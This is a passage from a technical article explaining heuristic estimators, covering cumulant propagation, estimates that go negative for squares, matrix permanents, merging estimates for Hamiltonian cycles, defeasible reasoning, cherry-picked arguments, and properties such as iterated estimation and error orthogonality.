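| Third cumulant with C and D | κ(A, C, D) + κ(B, C, D) | E[A]κ(B, C, D) + E[B]κ(A, C, D) + Cov(A, C)Cov(B, D) + Cov(A, D)Cov(B, C) + κ(A, B, C, D) |

All these rules are exact. Errors enter only when the program sets an untracked term to 0. Mean propagation drops Cov(A, B), and covariance propagation drops κ(A, B, C).

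In the example, covariance propagation dropped the term κ(z, z², z) from the covariance of z³ with z. The product rule for third cumulants, with z in all four places, gives this term the value 0 + 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 = 2. The covariance of z³ with z is then 1 + 2 = 3, so the estimate for z⁴ is also 3, which is now exact.

Tracking enough cumulants always gives the exact answer, because the rules lead back to the inputs, whose cumulants are all known. But a circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 variances and covariances, 167 million third cumulants and 42 billion fourth cumulants, so the program has to track only some of them.

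### Arguments as lists of cumulants

A heuristic argument in this system is a list of cumulants to track. The program calculates the cumulants on the list and treats all others as 0. If it receives several arguments, it combines their lists, so order and repetition make no difference.

Suppose the program always tracks means, and Alice's argument for the z⁴ circuit lists only the variance of z. The estimate for z² becomes 1, but the estimate for z⁴ stays at 0, because the program is not tracking the covariance of z³ with z. Bob's argument lists only that covariance, and by itself it also leaves the estimate for z⁴ at 0, because the program calculates the covariance from the variance of z, which it sets to 0 by default. With both arguments the estimate for z⁴ is 1, and if Carol adds κ(z, z, z²) it becomes 3.

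These arguments suggest what to calculate but contain no numbers or claims. They therefore can't include a false statement, although someone could still make the program's output misleading by choosing which cumulants to list.

The running time grows roughly with the square of the combined list's length. Christiano and colleagues note that if only a few cumulants of very high order matter, a good list can reduce the time from exponential to polynomial. They offer the system mainly as a concrete illustration, and do not claim that such lists can express many realistic arguments.

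### Squares with negative averages

The system's main fault is that it violates respect for proofs, and can give a negative estimate even for the average of a square. Take three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the arguments list Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z), which are both 0.9, but not Cov(X, Z). Expanding the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

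The program treats Cov(X, Z) as 0, so its estimate is −1.2. This is impossible, because the average of a square can't be negative.

The two known covariances restrict the third. We can write X as 0.9Y plus a remainder uncorrelated with Y, and do the same for Z. Each remainder has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the covariance of the two remainders lies between −0.19 and 0.19. Cov(X, Z) is 0.81 plus that covariance, so it lies between 0.62 and 1. The program presumes that X and Z are unrelated, even though both are closely related to Y.

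A better default is to assume that the two remainders are unrelated. Then Cov(X, Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate for the square is −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. The maximum-entropy distribution with the known means, variances and covariances also gives a covariance of 0.81. This approach resembles Tao's advanced heuristic, with Y as the source of the correlation. Christiano and colleagues think 0.81 is quite likely to be the "right" guess.

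The same guess works for longer chains. Suppose five variables in a chain each have variance 1, neighbors have covariance 0.9, and the program tracks no other covariances. Treating the others as zero, it estimates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ as 5 − 8(0.9) = −2.2. Under maximum entropy, variables two steps apart have covariance 0.9², those three steps apart have 0.9³, and so on, and the estimate becomes about 1.06. A program can calculate this estimate in time proportional to the number of variables whenever the tracked covariances form a tree, as they do in a chain.

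For other patterns, the program could find the maximum-entropy distribution by a slower method or track every covariance. Either remedy takes only polynomially longer, so Christiano and colleagues expect some readers not to worry about this failure. They still consider it a problem because they want estimates that are sensible before the program has calculated every covariance and that improve gradually as it does more work.

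In matrix terms, the problem is to fill in a partly known covariance matrix. A complete covariance matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. The LessWrong post *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered prizes for fast solutions to such problems. A commenter thought the first problem was very likely NP-hard, which would make a fast exact algorithm very unlikely. The theorem the commenter cited doesn't show this, because it is about matrices of limited rank, whose variables are all combinations of a few common sources, and covariance matrices in general have no such limit.

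### A missing sixth cumulant

Similar failures can still occur at higher orders when the program tracks every covariance. Suppose it tracks the first five cumulants of a single variable X. The variance is 1, the fourth cumulant, κ₄, is 100, and the other three are 0. The program does not track the sixth cumulant, κ₆, and presumes it is 0.

To find E[X⁴], we divide four copies of X into groups. A single group of four contributes 100, and there are three ways to form two pairs, each contributing 1, so E[X⁴] = 103. For E[X⁶], there are fifteen ways to divide six copies into a group of four and a pair, each contributing 100, and fifteen ways to form three pairs, each contributing 1. With κ₆ = 0, this gives E[X⁶] = 1,515. The program therefore estimates

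E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000E[X²] − 200E[X⁴] + E[X⁶] = 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(Christiano and colleagues print −8,485, because they take E[X⁴] to be 100 instead of 103.)

Again, the known values rule out the default. For any variable, E[X²] × E[X⁶] is at least the square of E[X⁴]. Here, E[X⁶] is at least 10,609, so κ₆ is at least 9,094.

Maximum entropy worked for the missing covariance, but it gives no answer here. Suppose X is almost always drawn from a Gaussian with variance just below 1, but with a tiny probability ε it is close to ±(100/ε)^¼, with either sign equally likely. The rare large values add about 100 to E[X⁴] but hardly affect the variance, so small adjustments can match all five known cumulants. If ε is 10⁻⁸, the large values are near ±316 and add only 0.001 to the variance, but about ten million to E[X⁶].

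As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches that of a standard Gaussian, the highest possible for a variance of 1. But a Gaussian has κ₄ = 0, not 100, so no distribution with the known cumulants reaches this maximum, and there is no maximum-entropy distribution to choose. As ε shrinks, E[X⁶] also grows without limit, and so does the estimate for the square.

In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is too hard to find. For example, the program may have the joint distribution of every set of five out of six variables, but not the cumulant of all six. Christiano and colleagues do not know how to approximate the maximum-entropy guess in polynomial time in this case. More generally, they know of no way to handle missing higher cumulants without an exponential slowdown.

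### Why not round up to zero?

Replacing a negative estimate with 0 whenever someone proves that the quantity can't be negative is an obvious repair, but it can violate linearity. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would change the estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² from −1.2 to 0, while the estimates for X², Y², Z², XY, YZ and XZ would still combine to −1.2.

To restore linearity, the program could change its estimate of Cov(X, Z), the only covariance it has not calculated. An estimate of 0 for the square requires Cov(X, Z) = 0.6, which is still below the minimum of 0.62. The estimate for (X − 1.8Y + Z)² would then be −0.04, which is also impossible.

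An estimate of 0 is also an extreme claim, because the square of X − 2Y + Z averages 0 only if X − 2Y + Z is essentially always 0. Christiano and colleagues object that this estimate amounts to assuming the missing terms exactly cancel the terms already calculated. Replacing negative estimates with 0 also discards information, since −1.2 and −9,085 both become 0.

Another option is to ignore arguments that lead to impossible estimates. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0, and the program is given only that Cov(A, B) and Cov(C, D) are both 1. These covariances are a reason to estimate E[ABCD] as 1 × 1 = 1. To be safe, the program could ignore them and return 0, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a program that ignores evidence like this might have to ignore nearly all evidence.

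The problem also affects Boolean circuits. If we write an AND gate as ab and an XOR gate as a + b − 2ab, cumulant propagation can estimate the probability that a circuit outputs 1 as less than 0 or more than 1. Neyman's theorem about fast estimators doesn't fully justify these impossible estimates, because cumulant propagation gives a negative estimate for a square even after someone points out that it is a square.

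Christiano and colleagues would consider it a major step to find an estimator that respects sum-of-squares proofs, a simple but powerful way to show that a quantity can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The estimator would also have to keep the information in the known cumulants, which rounding discards.

### The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix

Filling in missing cumulants may not be the best approach, so Christiano and colleagues also pose a test problem about matrix permanents that doesn't involve cumulants. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 matrix, it has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the terms, and computers can calculate it quickly, but nobody knows a fast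 way to calculate permanents.

In this problem, an argument is a list of terms to calculate, and the estimator counts the rest as 0. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, its permanent is a sum of squares and so can't be negative, but the listed terms can add up to a negative number.

A 3 × 3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else is positive semidefinite. Its permanent has six terms. The product of the diagonal entries is 1, three terms use one diagonal entry and equal ¼ each, and two terms use no diagonal entries and equal −⅛ each. The permanent is therefore 1 + ¾ − ¼ = 1.5. But if an argument includes only the two negative terms, the estimate is −0.25. Rounding this up to 0 means assuming that the other four terms add up to 0.25, when they add up to 1.75.

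This is closely related to the failure of cumulant propagation. If X, Y and Z are Gaussian variables with mean 0 and this covariance matrix, then E[(XYZ)²] is the same sum with different weights. The diagonal term counts once, the terms equal to ¼ count twice, and the terms equal to −⅛ count four times. The total is again 1.5, but the two negative terms now add up to −1.

Each term corresponds to a permutation, a way of matching rows to columns. Christiano and colleagues have a better estimator for lists of permutations that commute, meaning that applying them in any order gives the same result. It treats each term as a correlation between two random variables and then uses maximum entropy. The permutations for the two negative terms in the example commute, but those in many other lists do not, and the researchers did not know how to extend the method to them.

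### Later work on permanents

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues consider estimates of a permanent that cover all its terms at once. An n × n matrix has n! terms, so its permanent is n! times the average term. If we presume that the choice of column in each row is independent of the others, the average term is the product of the row averages, which gives the row estimate. The column estimate does the same with columns, and the matrix estimate uses the average of the whole matrix for every factor.

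The matrix with rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) has permanent 2. The row estimate is 6 × 1 × 1 × ⅓ = 2, the column estimate is 2.67 and the matrix estimate is 2.82.

Linear regression can combine the three estimates into a weighted sum, with weights that minimize the average squared error on random matrices. For 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, the best combination is about 0.87 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.30 times the matrix estimate. Although these weights are the best on average, they can give an impossible answer for a particular matrix. If a matrix has one entry of 10 and eight zeros, its row and column estimates are 0 and its matrix estimate is 8.23, so the regression gives about −2.5. The true permanent is 0, and it can't be negative because the matrix has no negative entries.

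Christiano and colleagues find a more natural combination for matrices without negative entries. They multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. The matrix estimate ignores the rule that a term takes one entry from each row and each column. Multiplying it by the ratio of the row estimate to the matrix estimate corrects for the rows, and the corresponding ratio corrects for the columns. For the matrix of ones and zeros above, this gives 2 × 2.67/2.82 = 1.89. The result can't be negative for these matrices.

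But this formula doesn't solve the positive semidefinite problem. In the 3×3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, every row and column adds up to 0. All three estimates are then 0, so the formula gives 0/0, while the true permanent is 1.5.

Christiano and colleagues also cite a proof that it is NP-hard to approximate the permanent of an n × n positive semidefinite matrix to within a factor of e^(0.577n), which is about three trillion for n = 50. So probably no fast estimator is even roughly right on every such matrix. This does not rule out a reasonable heuristic estimator, because it only has to make sensible use of the arguments it receives and may still be far from the true value.

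Much better approximations exist for matrices without negative entries. *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time* (2026) gives the first fast deterministic algorithm for computing lower and upper bounds whose ratio grows more slowly than exponentially with n. The first result in this line of work, from 1998, allowed a factor of eⁿ. Every term of these permanents is at least 0, so a partial sum cannot be negative. Positive semidefinite matrices are harder because large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel.

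The Alignment Research Center has since returned to permanents with a different aim. Its post *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 towards outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, a more concrete goal than its earlier ones. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that are competitive with sampling on several types of random problem, including random permanents. The 2022 problem was instead to find a sensible estimate for any positive semidefinite matrix and any list of terms. If only accuracy counts, and the true average of a square is 0.02, then an estimate of −0.01 is better than one of 0.1, even though the average of a square can't be negative.

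## How should an estimate change when new arguments arrive?

Cumulant propagation handles a new argument simply, by adding the new cumulants to its list and recalculating. Most heuristic arguments don't come as lists of cumulants, so a more general estimator would need a way to determine how each new argument affects the ones it already has. Philosophers studied how new information overturns a reasonable conclusion decades before anyone proposed heuristic estimators, and one of their distinctions is useful here.

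### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is information that should make someone withdraw a defeasible conclusion, even though they can keep all the premises. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist then tells them that some swans are not white. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to believe the conclusion is false.

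Next, a reliable friend called Simon tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater for the inference from Herbert's testimony. It removes the support his testimony provided, but it is not itself a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. The original conclusion then becomes reasonable again.

Either a rebutting or an undercutting defeater can change a numerical estimate. In the estimate for Fermat's equation with fourth powers, checking the case a = 6 rebuts the claim that this case has about a 0.5% chance of containing a solution. In the circuit that outputs 1 only when ten intermediate values are all 1, discovering that two of the values are almost always equal is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for multiplying by a separate factor of ½ for each value.

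The distinction is less sharp for numerical estimates than for claims about swans. Christiano and colleagues point out that even the check of a = 6 is technically a failure of the presumption of independence, because the two properties they had treated as independent never occurred together in that range. It is often more useful to ask how much of the estimate a defeater affects. The check changes one term, while a relation between solutions of different sizes can change every term.

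Someone who learns that Herbert is incompetent can ignore him, but an estimator always has to return a number. An argument that undercuts one of its steps must therefore also supply a replacement for that step. This is easy for the circuit, because the estimator can treat the two equal values as one.

One type of undercutting defeater does show how much an estimate should change. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, considers someone who draws a conclusion about a case from the probability for cases of that type, then learns a further fact about the case that changes the probability. He calls this fact a subproperty defeater. For example, someone who learns that x + 2 is odd should double their estimate of the chance that x + 2 is prime. But if they learn two facts, and know the probability given each but not given both, they have two reasons to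 change the estimate and no rule for combining them.

### Merging two estimates

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the problem of estimating the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles in a weighted directed graph. The graph consists of points, called vertices, joined by arrows, called edges, and each edge has a number called its weight. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. A graph with n vertices has (n − 1)! possible Hamiltonian cycles, so adding up their weights is impractical for large graphs. Even deciding whether any cycle has a non-zero weight is NP-hard.

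We can check the answer in a graph with three vertices. Suppose both edges out of vertex 1 have weight 4 and the other four edges have weight 1. There are two cycles, 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1. Each uses one heavy edge and two light ones, so each has weight 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and the total is 8.

The naive estimate is based on the assumption that the edges of a cycle are like edges picked at random. The average weight is 2, so each cycle should weigh about 2³ = 8. One argument for revising this is that a cycle leaves each vertex exactly once, so we should average the weights of the edges out of each vertex and multiply the three averages. Another is that a cycle enters each vertex exactly once, so we should do the same with the edges into each vertex.

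| Estimate | Weight per cycle | Total for two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 16 |
| From outgoing edges | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 8 |
| From incoming edges | 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 | 12.5 |
| True value | 4 | 8 |

Christiano and colleagues merge the two arguments by applying the presumption of independence again. Choosing one estimate, or averaging 8 and 12.5, would not use all the information. If three edges are drawn at random, with repeats allowed and with probability proportional to weight, they can form a cycle only if they leave three different vertices and enter three different vertices. The first condition holds with probability 1/9, half of what it would be if all edges had equal weight. The second holds with probability 17%, 0.78 times its equal-weight value. If the two conditions are independent, both corrections apply in full, and the merged estimate is 16 × 0.5 × 0.78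 = 6.25. This equals 8 × 12.5 / 16, which has the same form as the combination of row and column estimates for permanents.

(The formula that Christiano and colleagues print has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, which must be a slip. If all six edges weigh 1, the true total and all three separate estimates are 2, but the printed formula gives 4.)

The formula assumes that no edge has a negative weight. When some do, Christiano and colleagues merge the estimates for positive and negative cycles separately and then subtract. The relative error can be large if the two results nearly cancel.

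Christiano and colleagues found that on many types of random graph the merged estimate was better than either estimate it combines. On others, such as graphs where a few edges have most of the weight, it was much worse than even the naive estimate. Drawing the same edge twice makes both conditions fail, so the conditions tend to fail together, and repeats are common when a few edges are very heavy. This undercuts the merging step and suggests presuming instead that the conditions are independent only among draws without repeats, which means dividing by the probability of drawing no edge twice. (The paper says "multiply", but its derivation divides.) In the three-vertex graph this probability is 40%, compared with 56% for equal weights, so the estimate rises from 6.25 to about 8.6.

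An estimator can also use the calculated weights of individual cycles. Under the merged estimate of 6.25, each of the two cycles should weigh 3.125. If someone calculates that the first one weighs 4, the estimate for the total rises by the difference, to 7.125. Calculating the second cycle's weight brings the estimate to 8.

Christiano and colleagues say that it would be a serious obstacle to defining a good estimator if some pairs of arguments could not be plausibly merged. The graph example shows only that one pair can be. To merge that pair, someone had to invent the random draw of edges and then notice the problem with repeats. An estimator would need a rule for doing both with arguments its designers have never seen.

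### Correct arguments that make an estimate worse

In the three-vertex graph, the estimate from outgoing edges was exactly right at 8, but adding the argument about incoming edges changed it to 6.25, even though both arguments rest on true facts about cycles. Christiano and colleagues use the term "monotonic improvement" for the desirable property that a valid argument never increases the error. They left it out of their six requirements because they expect even an ideal estimator to violate it.

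Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator has no reason to favor either sign. Its estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2.

No better estimator could avoid this, because knowing that A = 1 doesn't reveal the other two signs. The revision still improves the estimate on average. Given that A = 1, the four combinations of B and C are equally likely. The new estimate is closer to the truth in three and further away in one, and the average error falls from 1.5 to 1.

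A proof that A + B + C is at least 1 can only rule out false values of the sum. A proof that A = 1 also leaves fewer possible values, but the estimator still has to use defaults for B and C. If the error in the default for A happened to cancel the errors in those defaults, replacing it with the proven value can make the estimate of the sum worse.

Revising an estimate as arguments arrive does little harm when people choose the arguments without regard to what they will show. Christiano and colleagues (2024) compare a good estimator to a Bayesian reasoner, who cannot predict which way new evidence will move their estimate, because if they could, they would have moved it already. But when someone picks arguments for their effect, anyone who knows what that person wants can predict the direction well.

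### Cherry-picked arguments

Christiano and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe examples. In each, the quantity is, or depends on, a sum of many terms, and each argument is an exact calculation of one term. As with the Liouville function, the estimator treats the terms not yet calculated as unrelated and averaging 0, so it adds up only the terms calculated so far.

Suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 55 are +1 and 45 are −1, so it equals 10. Someone who wants a low estimate can submit only the 45 negative terms, which gives −45 even though every calculation they submit is correct. The estimate recovers if somebody else submits the rest, but for long sums that takes a lot of work. With a million terms of +1 or −1, the true sum is typically within a thousand or two of 0, while the positive terms alone add up to about 500,000. The estimate is safe only once the estimator has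 seen a large fraction of the terms.

Now consider an infinite sum with terms ±1, ±1/2^⅔, ±1/3^⅔ and so on, where each sign is decided by a coin flip. With probability 1 the sum converges, typically to a value within about 2 of 0. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. Someone can therefore push the estimate up to 100 by submitting roughly the first 150,000 positive terms. An opponent can then bring it down to −100 with about 1.2 million negative terms, and the first person can push it up again. However many terms the estimator has already seen, either of them can still move the estimate as far as they like.

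**Debates.** Christiano and colleagues show that the estimate can also go wrong when two opponents take turns submitting terms. Suppose the denominators stay the same, but each numerator is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages 0. One debater always submits the largest positive term left, and the other always submits the largest negative one. The positive numerators are twice as big but half as common, so the debater arguing for a high value has to move along the series faster. Because the denominators grow slowly, this shrinks that debater's terms by less than the bigger numerators enlarge them. After a million turns each, the estimate is about 59, while the true sum is typically within 3 or so of 0. If the debate continues, the estimate grows without limit.

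Limiting the length of arguments doesn't solve this, because all the arguments in the debate are equally long. The side that can make its case in fewer steps has an advantage, whether or not it is right.

**Provable bounds.** An estimate may never settle, even if someone proves that the quantity lies in a fixed range. Suppose we cut off the earlier infinite sum with ±1 numerators at −1 and 1, so that a total of 5 counts as 1. Nobody can now push the estimate to 100, but if someone submits terms adding up to −100, the estimator will assign almost no probability to the remaining terms bringing the total back above −1, so its estimate will be close to −1. An opponent can then submit enough positive terms to bring the estimate close to 1, and the two can keep moving it back and forth forever, whatever the true value is.

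These examples rely on terms whose sizes add up to infinity. If the denominators are instead 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the terms together can contribute at most about 1.64. Once someone has submitted the first thousand terms, no selection from the rest can move the estimate by more than 0.001. The acceptance test for estimators requires this kind of stability.

Christiano and colleagues think that the worst failures occur only for "poorly behaved" quantities. They suspect that some analogue of the condition on the sizes of terms would guarantee that an estimate settles, but they do not know how to define it for quantities that are not simple sums. They find it disappointing that a provable bound is not enough. They accept that if a subtler form of cherry-picking worked on quantities in general, it would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments". Their impression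 that it does not is based on examples, and they have no theorem yet that rules it out.

Another remedy is to reason about where the arguments came from. In the sum of 100 terms, suppose we know that the person checked every term and submitted all the negative ones. The other 55 terms must then be positive, so the sum must be 10. In less extreme cases, knowing that someone looked for the strongest argument on one side still suggests that no stronger one was available.

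A heuristic estimator can't account for how its arguments were chosen, because its only inputs are a quantity and a set of arguments. If one person submits 45 negative terms after an honest random draw and another submits the same 45 after searching for negative terms, the estimator has to return −45 both times. Christiano and colleagues therefore interpret its output as a reasonable belief only when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Anyone who receives arguments from someone with a stake in the estimate needs a separate theory of how that person chose them.

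### Why formal argumentation does not give a number

Logicians and computer scientists have developed precise theories of which arguments a reasoner should accept when some of them conflict. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Defeasible reasoning is non-monotonic, since a new premise such as Simon's remark can take a conclusion away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, non-monotonic logics typically let a conclusion follow if it holds in the most normal situations that fit the premises, or in nearly all situations that fit them.

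In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory that uses only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. In the swan example, Herbert's testimony and the observations of white swans attack each other, and Simon's remark attacks the inference from Herbert's testimony. The observations and Simon's remark form an admissible set, so the theory correctly restores the original conclusion.

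If two equally reliable people come in from outside and one reports rain while the other denies it, each report attacks the other. This gives two largest admissible sets, each containing one report. Dung also defines a more cautious choice, the grounded set, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds those they defend. Here it is empty. Pollock likewise concludes that we should form no belief about the weather. In the system summarized in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons 2021), both reports are "provisionally defeated", because each is undefeated under one consistent assignment of statuses and defeated under the other.

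For the three-vertex graph, we could treat the arguments for totals of 8 and 12.5 as attacking each other. Dung's theory would then let us accept either one or neither. It could not produce 6.25, because neither argument has that conclusion. To get 6.25, we have to examine the content of the arguments, see that each corrects the same naive estimate for a different reason, and presume that the reasons are independent.

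Cherry-picking is even harder to detect this way. The calculations of 45 negative terms do not attack one another, and no correct calculation of another term attacks them. They are therefore all acceptable, and the mistake is in what the estimator assumes about the terms nobody submitted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one system among these theories that gives numeric weights to the reasons for and against a conclusion, and several proposals that measure the strength of arguments by probabilities. These numbers measure how well an argument supports a conclusion such as "the total is 8", but they don't estimate the total itself. If the argument for 8 is stronger than its rival, the reasoner concludes that the total is 8 and does not adjust that figure to reflect the rival's evidence.

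Pollock's own degrees of justification can behave very differently from estimates. He holds that a conclusion is as well justified as the weakest premise or step in the argument for it. An argument from ten premises can then be as strong as an argument from one, whereas ten independent events, each with probability 0.9, have only a 35% chance of all happening. He also holds that two separate arguments for the same conclusion justify it no more than the better one does alone. Merging the graph estimates relies on the opposite view, since both arguments lower the naive estimate and the merged estimate is lower than the one either argument gives alone. In the same 2001 paper, Pollock does accept that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still weaken it.

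Numerical estimates also avoid some problems that are hard to solve in these theories. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, there is a very good reason to believe that each ticket will lose, but these beliefs together contradict the fact that one will win. Pollock's solution is that the arguments defeat one another, so we should conclude only that each ticket is very unlikely to win. An estimator that gives each ticket a one-in-a-million probability of winning avoids the contradiction, because the probabilities add up to one, which is the number of winners.

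Theories of both kinds lack an independent standard of correctness. Pollock ultimately tests a theory by whether it matches human intuitions about good reasoning, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock has nothing else to appeal to. The acceptance test for heuristic estimators also relies on which arguments experts find convincing. But researchers can at least compare an estimate with the true value in cases small enough to calculate. Christiano and colleagues learned from such a comparison that their merged estimate failed on graphs with a few very heavy edges.

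## How can an estimator be judged when the true answer is unknown?

Anyone can calculate the total weight of the cycles in a three-vertex graph and see which estimate came closest. But people want heuristic estimators for questions whose true answers can't be calculated, such as those about SHA-256. For these questions, estimators have to be judged by how their answers relate to one another or by how well they do on similar problems.

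Christiano and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that an estimator, like the Bayesian reasoner in the previous section, should not be able to predict its own errors. Most of their paper is about the difficulty of turning this principle into a condition that a program can pass or fail.

### Predictable errors with two coins

Let Y be the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the expectation of Y is 1. After it, the expectation is 1.5 if the coin landed heads and 0.5 if it landed tails. These are equally likely, so the later expectation is 1 on average, the same as the expectation now. This is an example of the law of iterated expectations:

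E[E[Y | first toss]] = E[Y].

Someone who estimated 1 but knew that their estimate after the first toss would average 1.2 could improve their estimate immediately by changing it to 1.2.

An estimator can satisfy the law and still make predictable errors. Suppose an observer overreacts, estimating 2 after heads and 0 after tails. These estimates still average 1. But after heads the true number averages 1.5, so the observer's estimate is too high by 0.5 on average, and after tails it is too low by the same amount. Anyone who hears the estimate can predict which way it is likely to be wrong.

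A stronger law rules this out. The error of a correct expectation (the true number minus the estimate) is uncorrelated with anything calculated from the same information. To test the observer, we can multiply the error by the estimate and average over the four possible outcomes. The average is 0 for the correct estimates and −0.5 for the overreacting observer's estimates.

### Iterated estimation and error orthogonality

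Christiano and colleagues propose a version of each law for heuristic estimators. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a subset of it. The iterated estimation property is

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

The inner estimate uses all the arguments in Π. The outer estimate is a guess at the inner estimate's value, based on the smaller set.

In the earlier example of the sixth digits of twenty square roots, the proof for √101 raised the estimated sum from 90 to 90.5, and the proof for √102 brought it back to 90. Suppose an estimator that has only the first proof must predict what its estimate will be once it has both. It should predict 90.5. The correct answer is 90, and the estimator could find it by processing the second proof, but it is only supposed to use the arguments it receives. If it predicted 92, it would be predicting that the second proof would raise the estimate by 1.5, so 90.5 would not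 be its best guess of the sum.

The second property, error orthogonality, involves another quantity X and two subsets of Π, called Π₁ and Π₂:

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second the estimate of X. If the estimated product were not 0, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. The overreacting observer violates the corresponding law for expectations.

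The condition that Π₁ is a subset of Π matters. Let X be the digit of √101. Suppose the estimate of X uses the proof of that digit, while the estimate of Y uses no arguments. A high digit tends to go with a sum above 90, and if the digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely, the estimated product is 8.25. This product doesn't show a fault in the estimate of Y, because that estimate was made without the proof.

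An estimator can satisfy both properties and still be badly wrong. Suppose its default for an unknown digit is 8 instead of 4.5. Its estimate of the sum starts at 160, and the proof for √101 changes it to 5 + 19 × 8 = 157. The true sum is 78, so the twenty proofs lower the estimate by about 4 each on average, and an observer could soon predict the direction of the next change. The estimator itself predicts no change, because its estimate for the next digit is still 8. It satisfies both properties because they require only that the estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

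### Why these properties are hard to check

A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing when it is asked to estimate Ẽ(Y, Π) from a smaller set of arguments Π′, and simply returning Ẽ(Y, Π′). The equation would then hold even if the program handled arguments badly. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how an estimator treats quantities in general.

They do not know whether this trick is compatible with the other requirements. It can conflict with respect for proofs. Suppose Π′ contains a proof that the later estimate of Y will not be negative. The estimator must then predict a non-negative value for that later estimate. But the trick makes it return its present estimate of Y, which could be −1.2, as in the cumulant propagation example. It is an open question whether a cleverer special case could avoid all such conflicts.

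The properties also give little help to someone designing an estimator. A useful requirement would fix the answers to simple questions, as the constants requirement does. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation includes the estimator's own code in the quantity to be estimated, so it is hard to learn anything from the equation until someone has written that code.

### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

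To avoid asking an estimator about itself, Christiano and colleagues consider its average performance on many problems. They choose a probability distribution over quantities Y and a predictor X, which is something easy to calculate about each problem. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of

(Y − f(Y)) × X

over the distribution is 0. If X is always 1, this means that the average error is 0. If X is the estimate itself, it means that the error is uncorrelated with the estimate, and the estimator is called self-accurate. In general, an estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its average squared error.

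For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution. The estimator 3b ignores a, so its error is 2a. This error averages 0 and is uncorrelated with 3b, so the estimator passes both of those tests. But it is not a-accurate, because the average of 2a × a is 2.

The estimator with a default of 8 would fail this standard, as long as the distribution contained enough ordinary square roots. The standard also suggests a way to merge arguments. Each argument gives an estimate, and linear regression finds the weighted sum of these estimates with the smallest average squared error. This sum is automatically self-accurate and accurate with respect to every estimate in it. Christiano and colleagues tried this approach on two problems.

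### First barrier: products of Gaussian variables

The first problem is to estimate the average product of n related Gaussian variables with mean 0. The exact answer has one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables it is

Cov(1,2)Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)Cov(2,3).

Christiano and colleagues get a distribution of problems by drawing every covariance independently from the standard Gaussian and making the variances large enough for the covariances to be possible. An argument is a set of pairings, and its estimate is the sum of their terms. Any partial sum of this kind is self-accurate with an average error of 0, because the terms average 0 and are uncorrelated.

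Suppose one argument covers the first and second terms above, and another covers the first and third. Adding the two estimates would count the first term twice. Regression instead gives each estimate a weight of 2/3, which reduces the average squared error from 1 to 1/3. Finding these weights requires knowing how many pairings the two arguments share.

For four variables, we can count the shared pairings by hand. For larger problems, an argument can cover a very large set of pairings without listing them. For example, an argument that sorts twenty variables into groups of four and pairs them only within groups covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings, and a program can add up their terms by multiplying five sums of three terms each. Christiano and colleagues prove that even when two arguments are this easy to evaluate, counting the pairings they share can be infeasible.

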